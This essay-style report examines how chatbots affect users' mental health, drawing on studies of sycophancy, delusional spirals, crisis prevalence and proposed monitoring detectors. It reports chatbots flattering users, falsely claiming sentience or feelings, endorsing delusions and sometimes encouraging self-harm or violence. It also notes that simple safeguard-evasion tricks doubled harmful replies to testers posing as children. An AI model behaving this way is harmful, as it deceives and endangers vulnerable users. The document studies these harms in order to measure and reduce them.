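In 2025, OpenAI began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. In a statement about privacy, it said it would build fully automated systems to detect safety problems, and that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might go to "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". In a later account of its safety work, the company said it could cut off users who appeared to be planning violence, and would guide people at risk of self-harm towards crisis services, professionals or someone they trusted.

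Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages for disturbing content. By December 2026 the team could not keep up. One woman, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

Suppose, for illustration, that users send two billion messages a day and software flags one in 100,000 for review, or 20,000 a day. If a reviewer can judge 200 a day, reading enough of each conversation to understand it, the company needs 100 reviewers on duty every day. Halving the number of flags would halve the work, but the discarded flags might include the only one on somebody's account.

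More reviewers would also mean more strangers reading private conversations. A user who knows that staff may read her messages might stop confiding in the chatbot, and she might not confide in anyone else. This is a serious reason to keep the team small, but not so small that it reads the worst messages too late. OpenAI could hire more reviewers without expanding the kinds of conversation that software sends them.

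### OpenAI's later changes

After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Microsoft had limited the length of Bing's conversations more than two years earlier. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during very long sessions, and OpenAI says it works with more than 90 doctors in over 30 countries. The company also began routing sensitive conversations to a different model and offering parents alerts if a child seemed to be planning self-harm.

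The largest change came in August 2025, when GPT-5 became the new default model. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists and the campaign group Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found that it detected mental health problems better but still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. An MIT laboratory also found a clear improvement in simulated crises, though the model did less well when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

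Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Altman wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The A/B test in April had shown that friendliness and sycophancy could attract users in the same way, though a friendlier chatbot isn't necessarily sycophantic.

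OpenAI later introduced "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context from earlier conversations so that it can detect gradually emerging risks of self-harm or harm to others. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the summaries, so this protection seems to have had little downside for the company. OpenAI also retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

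By June 2026 several American states had subpoenaed OpenAI over possible harm to users. The company replied that it had built age prediction and tools for parents (Fortune, 2026). Outside testers found that some protections for teenagers didn't work as promised. Common Sense Media reached that conclusion about "ChatGPT for Teens" in October (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Chakarian (2026) described failures in the alerts in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, and noted that OpenAI had just released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT.

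In November the Center for Countering Digital Harm, another campaign group, posed as children and judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful. Simple tricks for getting around the safeguards raised this to 82%. The alerts to parents failed in almost every case, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The testers chose what to ask, so 41% is not the share of real children's conversations that go wrong. Their choice of questions matters less for the result on alerts, because an alert either reaches a parent or doesn't. The group's research is also helping Oregon, which sued OpenAI that month for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents.

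### The four dates

Different harms have different starting dates, so the table separates three of them.

| | Emotional reliance | Suicidal crises | Delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented signal | 2020: Replika users' posts and the debate at OpenAI | 2020: Krueger's tests | 2023: Østergaard's editorial |
| First systematic study | 2024: OpenAI and MIT begin their research | 2025: OpenAI analyses a sample of conversations | 2025: the same analysis |
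| Official acceptance | None | None | None |
| First effective action | Unknown | August 2025, provisionally: GPT-5 | August 2025, provisionally: GPT-5 |
| Recognition lag | Open after 6 years | Open after 6 years | Open after 3 years |
| Action lag | Cannot be calculated | 5 years, provisionally | 2 years, provisionally |

GPT-5 is a provisional choice because testers showed that its answers were safer, but nobody has shown that fewer people came to harm. A public body may also have good reason not to accept a harm that researchers haven't established, so an open recognition lag is not necessarily a failure. In October 2025, without waiting for researchers to establish the harm, California passed a law requiring companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

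With those reservations, the response to delusions has been fast. GPT-5 came out two years after Østergaard's editorial, whereas the median time between the first published report of a drug reaction and the drug's withdrawal is six years. Changing a model is easier than withdrawing a drug, so the comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should.

Investigators also have a written record of the conversations. Adler could read every word ChatGPT sent to Brooks, whereas nobody in 1906 could measure the dust that the men in the asbestos carding room had breathed.

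People with influence also noticed the problem quickly. In July 2025, after a prominent OpenAI investor appeared to have a breakdown involving ChatGPT, others in the industry began to speak out (Wilkins, 2025, *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned*). Factory workers who breathed asbestos had no influential colleagues to speak out about the danger. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

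The speed of the response depended heavily on who complained and about what. When many users publicly mocked ChatGPT's flattery, OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days of completing its release. A few weeks later, Brooks privately reported serious psychological harm to the company, which replied with instructions for changing his nickname.

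## What do chatbots do to users' mental health and beliefs, as far as is known?

Most of the evidence on chatbots and mental health can't establish cause, because it comes from counting people in distress and reading their conversations. Allan Brooks's transcripts, for example, contain every word ChatGPT sent him, but they can't show whether he would have had a crisis without it. Randomised experiments can establish cause, and in several of them a flattering chatbot made ordinary people more certain of their own views. Trials on loneliness have found little effect on the average user, and nobody has run an experiment on whether chatbots cause psychosis.

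### How many users show signs of a crisis?

The most widely quoted numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company searched ChatGPT conversations for three kinds of trouble and estimated how common each was in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
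| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users belong to more than one group, so the rows can't be added to get a total. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) apply the percentages to 800 million weekly users and get about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. The figure of 490,000 for the first group assumes 700 million users. They note that nobody outside OpenAI has checked the estimates.

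Rare conditions are hard to count, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 250 users in a million are having a psychotic or manic crisis. The software detects 80% of them, or 200 people, and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, or about 500 people. The company would report 700 in a million, or 0.07%, although the true rate was 0.025% and most of the people flagged were not in crisis. If the software instead raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the same reported 0.07% would mean a true rate of 0.14%.

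Even a perfect count would not show whether chatbots cause mental health problems or whether their users have them more often than similar people who don't use chatbots, because nobody can search a week of those people's private messages. Psychiatric surveys measure something different, usually diagnoses over a year or a lifetime rather than signs in a week of messages. A survey would count a man with schizophrenia who asks ChatGPT only for recipes, but OpenAI's estimate would not.

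Repeating the count with the same method could show whether signs of crisis became more common after an update, but OpenAI has warned that its future figures may not be directly comparable with these.

### Danish psychiatric records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who had predicted chatbot-fuelled delusions in 2023, later searched psychiatric patients' notes for signs of such delusions with Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen. The notes covered nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region from September 2022 to June 2025. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) says they searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings they had asked ChatGPT to suggest.

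The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read them separately, settled their disagreements, and concluded that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. Eleven of these had worse delusions. In six cases the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about self-injury. Five patients with eating disorders had used chatbots to fixate on calories. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

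Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is 0.07%, coincidentally the same as OpenAI's percentage for psychosis and mania. OpenAI counted possible symptoms among all users in one week, while the Danish team counted suspected harm among psychiatric patients over almost three years.

The 38 cases among 126 patients don't show that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots and a doctor has more reason to record chatbot use that seems to be part of the problem. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", and he may be right, but the records would also miss most patients whom a chatbot helped or didn't affect. The number of notes about chatbot use rose over time, which Aarhus University's *New research* attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

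The two readers also knew what they were looking for, because every note they read mentioned a chatbot. The team says the study doesn't prove a causal link, and some patients might have got worse anyway. The study's advantage over press reports is that its cases come from one health service's ordinary records, so nobody had to contact a journalist or a lawyer to be counted.

### Inside 19 people's conversations

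Clinical notes seldom record what the chatbot wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the press.

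The researchers listed 28 things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. They used Google's Gemini to label all the messages. In a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority judgment of human readers 78% of the time.

The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. About half the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about how to travel faster than light.

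Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence in 17% of these cases and encouraged it in a third. These numbers are small and come from unusual conversations, but a reply that encourages a suicidal person to self-harm is a failure whatever caused the person's despair.

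Some of the other percentages are weaker evidence of harm than they appear. Moore and colleagues counted a chatbot's summary of what the user had just said as a form of sycophancy, and such summaries appeared in 36% of its messages, but chatbots also summarise in healthy conversations. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it can't show how much more flattery these 19 people received than anyone else. It also excluded logs with no evidence of delusions, so all 19 people showed delusions because of how they were selected.

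Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The chatbot's declarations of love may have kept people talking, but a user who is already infatuated will probably both talk longer and bring up love more often.

Gemini's mistakes also suggest that automatic counts like OpenAI's should be treated with caution. Gemini flagged 133 messages for violent thoughts, and the researchers confirmed only 82, even though the logs were full of crises. In ordinary conversations, where real cases are much rarer, a larger share of an equally error-prone program's flags would be false alarms.

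### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT and OpenAI research that Sam Altman's staff argued over in March 2025 included a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything the person liked). At the end they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

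On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Holidays or the time of year could also have caused them.

The best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. But participants chose how long to talk, so whatever made them talk more could also have made them lonely.

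The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which solves only part of the problem. A participant who was not lonely at the start might go through a breakup in the second week, spend his evenings with ChatGPT, and report at the end that he is lonely. The adjustment would not account for the breakup, so in the data he would look like someone the chatbot had isolated. To find out whether long use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour.

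The random assignment allows a fair comparison between voice and text, but the analysis weakened it by comparing people who spent the same time on ChatGPT. In that analysis, voice users were slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent than text users, with coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. The version also affected how long people talked, with 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice. If an attractive voice did harm by keeping people talking, the analysis would hide that harm.

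The trial also provides very little evidence about the people in the news. Participants averaged just over five minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Brooks, by contrast, exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT in about three weeks.

OpenAI could observe heavier use on its own platform. For the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran classifiers over more than three million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, while a small number of heavy users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Even among heavy users, only a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend.

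### Companions and therapists

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested whether three weeks of regular conversation with a companion chatbot would help or harm people's relationships. They assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion every day or to play word games, which gave them the comparison group that the MIT trial lacked. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming.

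This is good evidence against a large effect on the average person within three weeks, but weak evidence against a small one. With about 90 people in each group, a trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.09, the size of the benefit from giving up Facebook for four weeks, it would need about 1,900 people in each group. The trial could also have missed an effect that takes longer than three weeks to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people, though people who are withdrawing from others may also be more likely to keep a companion.

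Some chatbots seem to help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Their symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. This is a weak comparison, because people on a waiting list receive no attention and know it. The result is still evidence against any claim that talking to a chatbot is bad for mentally ill people in general.

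However, it doesn't show that ChatGPT is good for them. A developer can design a therapy chatbot for patients and test it on them, whereas a general chatbot has to answer everyone. Many earlier therapy chatbots were simpler still. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes the original kind, which follows a decision tree written in advance. Such a program can be dull or unhelpful, but it can't generate new arguments for a conspiracy theory.

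### Flattery and the wish to apologise

The strongest evidence that chatbots change people concerns everyday judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 language models on requests for advice. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

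They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the more realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half were randomly assigned a sycophantic chatbot and half a non-sycophantic one. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other experiment, where people judged an invented conflict after reading a single reply, the effects were two to three times as large.

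The final version, published in *Science* in 2026, had more than 2,400 participants and found the same pattern. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) adds that people rated the two kinds of chatbot as equally objective. The flattery was hard to spot because it was rarely crude. When one man asked whether he had been wrong to spend two years pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed, the model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

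Participants were randomly assigned to a flattering or a franker chatbot, so the difference between the groups must be an effect of the chatbot. But because the comparison was between two chatbots, flattery may have made people more stubborn, the franker model may have made them less so, or both. The researchers also measured only what people intended to do just after the chat, and did not check a month later who had apologised. The "dependence" in the title refers to greater trust and a stronger wish to use the chatbot again, which is much weaker than emotional reliance that leads people to let friendships lapse.

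### Flattery and political certainty

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on politics with 3,285 people and four language models. The results suggest that short conversations with an agreeable chatbot can make people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagrees can make them less so. The agreeable chatbot also raised participants' opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. Participants saw it as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased.

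The researchers separated two parts of sycophancy. Validation, meaning warmth and praise, explained why people enjoyed the conversation, but it was a one-sided choice of facts that changed their opinions. A chatbot that stopped complimenting users but kept selecting facts this way would therefore mislead them just as much.

A user who believes that a chatbot is neutral also has little reason to check what it tells her. The earlier experiment with 2,784 participants found that people check less when checking takes effort. But becoming more certain about a political issue is not an illness, and none of these experiments, which lasted minutes, produced anything like a delusion.

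### Conversations that could distort reality

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for more serious distortion in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations without reading users' raw data. Among other things, they measured "reality distortion potential", which is whether a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs about the world. They found a severe form in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some, Claude had endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Severe vulnerability in the user was more common, at about one in 300.

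The researchers rated each conversation's potential for harm, not its outcome, because a transcript usually ends before the user does anything. They did find some signs of actual harm. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had supported, and others regretted sending personal messages it had written for them, including one who wrote, "it wasn't me".

The rate is also per conversation, not per person. If 1,000 users have 100 conversations each, a rate of one in 1,000 means 100 severe conversations. These could belong to 100 users who had one each, or to a single user whose conversations were all severe. That single user would be in far more danger, but the researchers couldn't tell these situations apart because privacy rules limited them to single transcripts.

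Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude may have changed, or different people may have started sending feedback. Users also rated conversations with such cases more favorably than average, which fits Cheng's finding that people prefer a chatbot that flatters them.

### How true facts can feed a false belief

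A few minutes of flattery slightly changes a user's confidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how small changes might add up over a long conversation. The model's imaginary user reasons perfectly, updating her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

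The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out believing there is a 50% chance that they are. In each round she voices an opinion, saying "dangerous" with a probability equal to her current belief that they are dangerous. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and tells her about one. Because vaccines are safe, each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to "safe" and a 40% chance of pointing to "dangerous". She knows these probabilities but assumes that the chatbot picks at random. Each piece she hears about that points to "dangerous" therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each piece that points to "safe" divides them by 1.5.

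An impartial chatbot gives a simulated user a "safe" item 60% of the time, so she almost always reaches the truth. If the chatbot always invents support for her latest opinion, her final belief depends on chance, and in half of those simulations she becomes 99% sure of the false belief.

More surprisingly, a chatbot that never lies can also mislead her. Suppose it always reports a true item that supports what she just said, if either of the two does. When she says "dangerous", the chance that at least one item agrees with her is:

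1 − 0.6² = 0.64

When she says "safe", the chance that both items contradict her, so that the chatbot has to report "dangerous", is:

0.4² = 0.16

If p is her current belief that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the next item points that way is:

0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p

At p = 0.5 this is 0.4, the same as with an impartial chatbot, and she drifts towards the truth. But it exceeds 0.5 once p is above about 0.71, and true facts then strengthen her false belief on average. Three items in a row that support the false belief can raise her confidence in it from 50% to 77%.

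Chandra and colleagues found that such spirals were less common with a truthful chatbot than with one that invented evidence, but they still happened. This matches the political experiments, in which selected facts persuaded people. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also made spirals less common but did not eliminate them.

The model proves that a user can spiral without being foolish or ill, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the woman in it is imaginary and has no other source of information. A real woman might mention her worries to a friend or a nurse, and a few independent facts could bring her back below the tipping point. By this reasoning, isolation would itself be dangerous, since someone who has stopped talking to other people is much closer to the woman in the model.

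Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, studied the reverse effect, of the user on the chatbot. They simulated 300 conversations between two copies of a language model, one playing an employee whose level of paranoia varied and the other a chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is fair evidence about how the model responds to paranoid messages, but very weak evidence about people, because a language model played the employee. However, two of the researchers had met patients with similar dynamics in British clinics.

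### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

The experiments make it plausible that a chatbot could strengthen a delusion. It is much harder to establish whether a chatbot can make somebody psychotic who would otherwise have stayed well. Psychiatrists are considering at least three possibilities: the chatbot causes the illness, it brings forward or worsens an illness that was already developing, or it merely features in an episode that would have happened anyway.

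Some cases of psychosis among chatbot users must be coincidental. In surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. If a quarter of a country's adults do so and 1,000 adults have a first psychotic episode, about 250 of them will have been using chatbots this way even if chatbots have no effect on psychosis. The real overlap could well be larger, because people who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly and avoid others, and chatbots are available at any hour.

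Delusions also tend to reflect the technology of the day. Moore and colleagues mention a famous description from 1919 of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. The machine didn't exist, so it can't have made them ill. Likewise, when a patient believes that ChatGPT is a god, the chatbot may be only the subject of the delusion and not the cause of the illness.

Au Yeung and colleagues think the present cases differ in an important way from delusions about radios or imaginary machines, because a chatbot answers, adding details to the delusion and new reasons to believe it. The reported cases also look unusual. They mainly involve delusions, often grandiose ones, and rarely the hallucinations or disordered speech common in other psychoses. But most of these cases reached researchers through the press, and journalists are more likely to write about someone who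 believes he has discovered new physics with ChatGPT than about someone who has become incoherent.

Supporters of the causal view often cite the lack of any history of mental illness in people like Brooks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody who has a first psychotic episode has had one before, and this was also true before chatbots existed.

Individual cases also tend to have several causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors primarily blamed the patient's drug use and regarded the chatbot as one of several things that made him worse. Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on ChatGPT's advice, and ketamine can itself distort a person's sense of reality. If that account is right, it makes little sense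 to ask whether the chatbot or the drug was responsible, because the chatbot led him to take more of the drug.

The dispute affects what doctors call the condition. A recognised diagnosis of "AI psychosis" would prompt them to ask about chatbots and let health services count cases, but the name would imply a cause that hasn't been proven. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis" and note that existing diagnoses may already allow for a chatbot as a trigger. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, also concludes that current evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Østergaard accepts that causation is hard to prove but thinks doctors already know enough to urge people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be careful. Both positions are reasonable, because advising caution requires less evidence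 than naming a disease.

### Evidence that could settle it

The three explanations predict different numbers of new cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 first episodes of psychosis a year and that everyone starts using chatbots on the same day. In the second row of the table, chatbots make 100 episodes a year happen twelve months earlier. In the third, they cause 100 episodes a year that would never otherwise have happened.

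| Explanation | Year before | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hastening | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Causing | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

If chatbots only hasten psychosis, the rise in cases is brief, because after the first year each year loses 100 cases to the year before and gains 100 from the year after. During the first year, the rise looks the same as if chatbots were causing new cases. People actually took up chatbots gradually, which would blur the rise, and drug use and other influences on psychosis changed in the same years. National records could therefore rule out a large effect more easily than they could confirm a small one. The records would also not show when a chatbot had made a patient's existing illness worse, which is the kind of harm the Danish team mostly suspected.

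Doctors who suspect a drug is causing symptoms sometimes stop it and watch whether the patient recovers. This test rarely works with chatbots, because a patient who loses access to ChatGPT on entering hospital usually also starts medication and gets some sleep that week, so the cause of any recovery is unclear. Following people at high risk to see whether heavy chatbot use or symptoms come first would be more informative. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusion over days or weeks, so such a study would need precise dates for both use and symptoms.

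Chatbot companies may be able to gather the best evidence, because they already assign users at random to different versions of a chatbot. If one version flatters more than another, any difference in later crises between the two groups would be an effect of the chatbot. But if 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, detecting a 10% relative increase would take about 2.4 million people in each group. No university could recruit that many, but each group would be only about 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

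It would be wrong for a company to give people a version it believed to be dangerous. Comparing versions it already planned to test is less objectionable, and OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025 was an opportunity to do this. The company would still have to measure crises by something other than the chats, because a version that users find easier to confide in might lead more of them to describe their symptoms and so appear to be making people ill. Hospital records from users who agreed to share them would avoid this problem.

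## What should companies track in conversations?

Companies should track their chatbots' replies, harm to users, and how conversations change as they get longer. Studying the replies can uncover risky behaviour by the chatbot, but a chat log doesn't show whether the user slept that night, argued with her husband or went into hospital. If a company waits for hospital records, it may learn of the harm long after it could have retrained the model.

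### Three layers of indicators

Companies could track what the chatbot says, how the conversation develops and what happens to the user. Each indicator below guards against a mistake or blind spot from an earlier case.

| Layer | What to count | Period | Past failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot says | Replies that agree with a false claim | Before each release, then weekly | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025 |
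| | Replies that claim feelings or urge the user to stay | Weekly | OpenAI's 2021 ban on adult content didn't address emotional reliance |
| | Replies to suicidal messages that suggest outside help | Before each release, then weekly | In 2020 a model gave disturbing guidance when Krueger tested it |
| How the conversation develops | Change in these rates as the conversation gets longer | First message to last, over days or weeks | Bing's chatbot made threats in long conversations |
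| | Safety flags per account | Weekly | Flags on Adam Raine's account allegedly rose from three a week to over 20 |
| | Hours of use, especially at night | Monthly | OpenAI set aside a proposal for break reminders in March 2025 |
| What happens to the user | Certainty, and openness to contrary evidence | Before and after a chat, and a month later | Tranquilliser patients could mistake relief from withdrawal for benefit |
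| | Sleep, time with other people, urge to keep chatting | Weekly for months, from before heavy use | Doctors mistook withdrawal for the patient's old anxiety |
| | Hospital admissions and self-harm | Years | No single doctor could see rofecoxib's effect on heart attacks |

Companies can see a change in a chatbot's replies within hours of an update, while a change in hospital admissions may take years to appear. Counting replies therefore partly addresses the problem of a product changing faster than anyone can measure its effects. But a company can't tell which replies matter unless it also looks at what happens to users.

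Every count also needs a denominator, a date and the exact model version. Without the version, an unrecorded change to the model could mislead investigators, as an unrecorded change to the ignition switch did at General Motors.

### Microsoft's detector

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft researchers published in November, describes a way to count risky replies with few resources. The method covers eight behavioural risk factors. In four of them, the chatbot claims to be conscious, to have a human past, to have a body or to feel emotions. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

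They built the detector in five steps:

1. They defined each behaviour and listed exceptions. "I miss you" counts as a claim of emotion, but "I'm happy to help" doesn't.
2. For each behaviour, software wrote 700 single questions and 300 short conversations meant to provoke it. Several language models answered, which produced 47,062 usable responses.
3. A language model judged each response against all eight behaviours. It did this three times, and the majority verdict became the label. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive.
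4. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.
5. The researchers trained a cheap classifier on the labels. It converts a response into 3,072 numbers and calculates a score for each behaviour. Likely cases go to a language-model judge, and a response counts only if the judge agrees.

The classifier exists to save money. In a random sample of ordinary conversations, it reduced the judge's work by about 97%.

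Two measures describe how well such a detector works:

Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Recall = correct flags ÷ all real cases

Microsoft's detector had an average precision of 0.86 and an average recall of 0.76 across the eight behaviours. If a chatbot sent 100 replies that claimed consciousness, the detector would, at those averages, catch 76 and miss 24. It would also wrongly flag about 12 other replies, since 76 correct flags out of 88 is roughly 0.86. Raising one measure usually lowers the other, because a detector that flags more readily misses fewer real cases but wrongly flags more replies.

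Both figures measure agreement with a single person, on a final test of only about 190 responses. Another reader might have judged some of those responses differently. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Precision also varies with the material. When the researchers checked flagged chatbot replies from conversations with people who had suffered delusions, about 97% of the flags were correct. For conversations with Replika, the companion app, the estimate was 76%, with wide uncertainty. Replika's chatbot often writes stage directions, such as a hug between asterisks, and whether these count as claiming to have a body is debatable. In ordinary conversations, the full detector flagged 1.5% of responses and the judge alone flagged only 0.4%. At least one of these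 figures looks wrong, because the detector should flag nothing that the judge rejects.

Akpinar and colleagues had no data on whether anyone was harmed, which is a larger gap. They acknowledge this and say that a separate study would need to follow users over time to find out which patterns predict harm. Their list also leaves out ordinary agreement with a false belief. A chatbot that praised a worthless formula for three weeks, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks, might show few of the eight warning signs.

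### Why long conversations need their own measures

Most safety tests send a chatbot one message or a short script and grade the final reply. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues argue that these tests miss how people come to harm. Multi-turn tests often stop at five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A user who sleeps less, sees fewer people and thinks about little besides the conversation can also get worse even if the chatbot never writes anything plainly unsafe.

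They want researchers to record when each warning sign first appears, whether it persists and whether the chatbot recovers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one version of a chatbot typically starts agreeing with a delusion after 15 replies and another after 60. Both would pass a five-reply test and fail a 100-reply test that graded only the last answer. Counting the replies before the first agreement would show that the second version typically took four times as long to start agreeing.

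Morrin and colleagues would also track what happens after a chatbot refuses to continue. They cite research on psychotherapy and crisis lines, where an abrupt ending can interrupt someone's recovery. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's refusal has the same effect, but a company that counts each refusal as a success won't find out whether it does.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have since used real conversations to test the effect of length. They took 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm. They gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply, which another model judged for one of 16 behaviours. They then returned to the original transcript for the following message, so every model faced the same conversation.

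The excerpts were at most 20 messages long. When the researchers added the preceding 350 messages, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A longer history also contains more bad replies for a model to imitate, so they adjusted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. An extra 100 messages was still associated with a rise of about four percentage points in delusional replies and six in romantic or friendly attachment, but with no clear change in sycophancy.

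Using a fixed transcript makes these tests fair, but they can't show whether a better reply would have changed the conversation, because the user in the transcript is answering the old chatbot. Simulated users can respond to new replies, though they are less realistic. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 kinds of user. Each combined one of five vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, with one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. Nine chatbots each talked to every user three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

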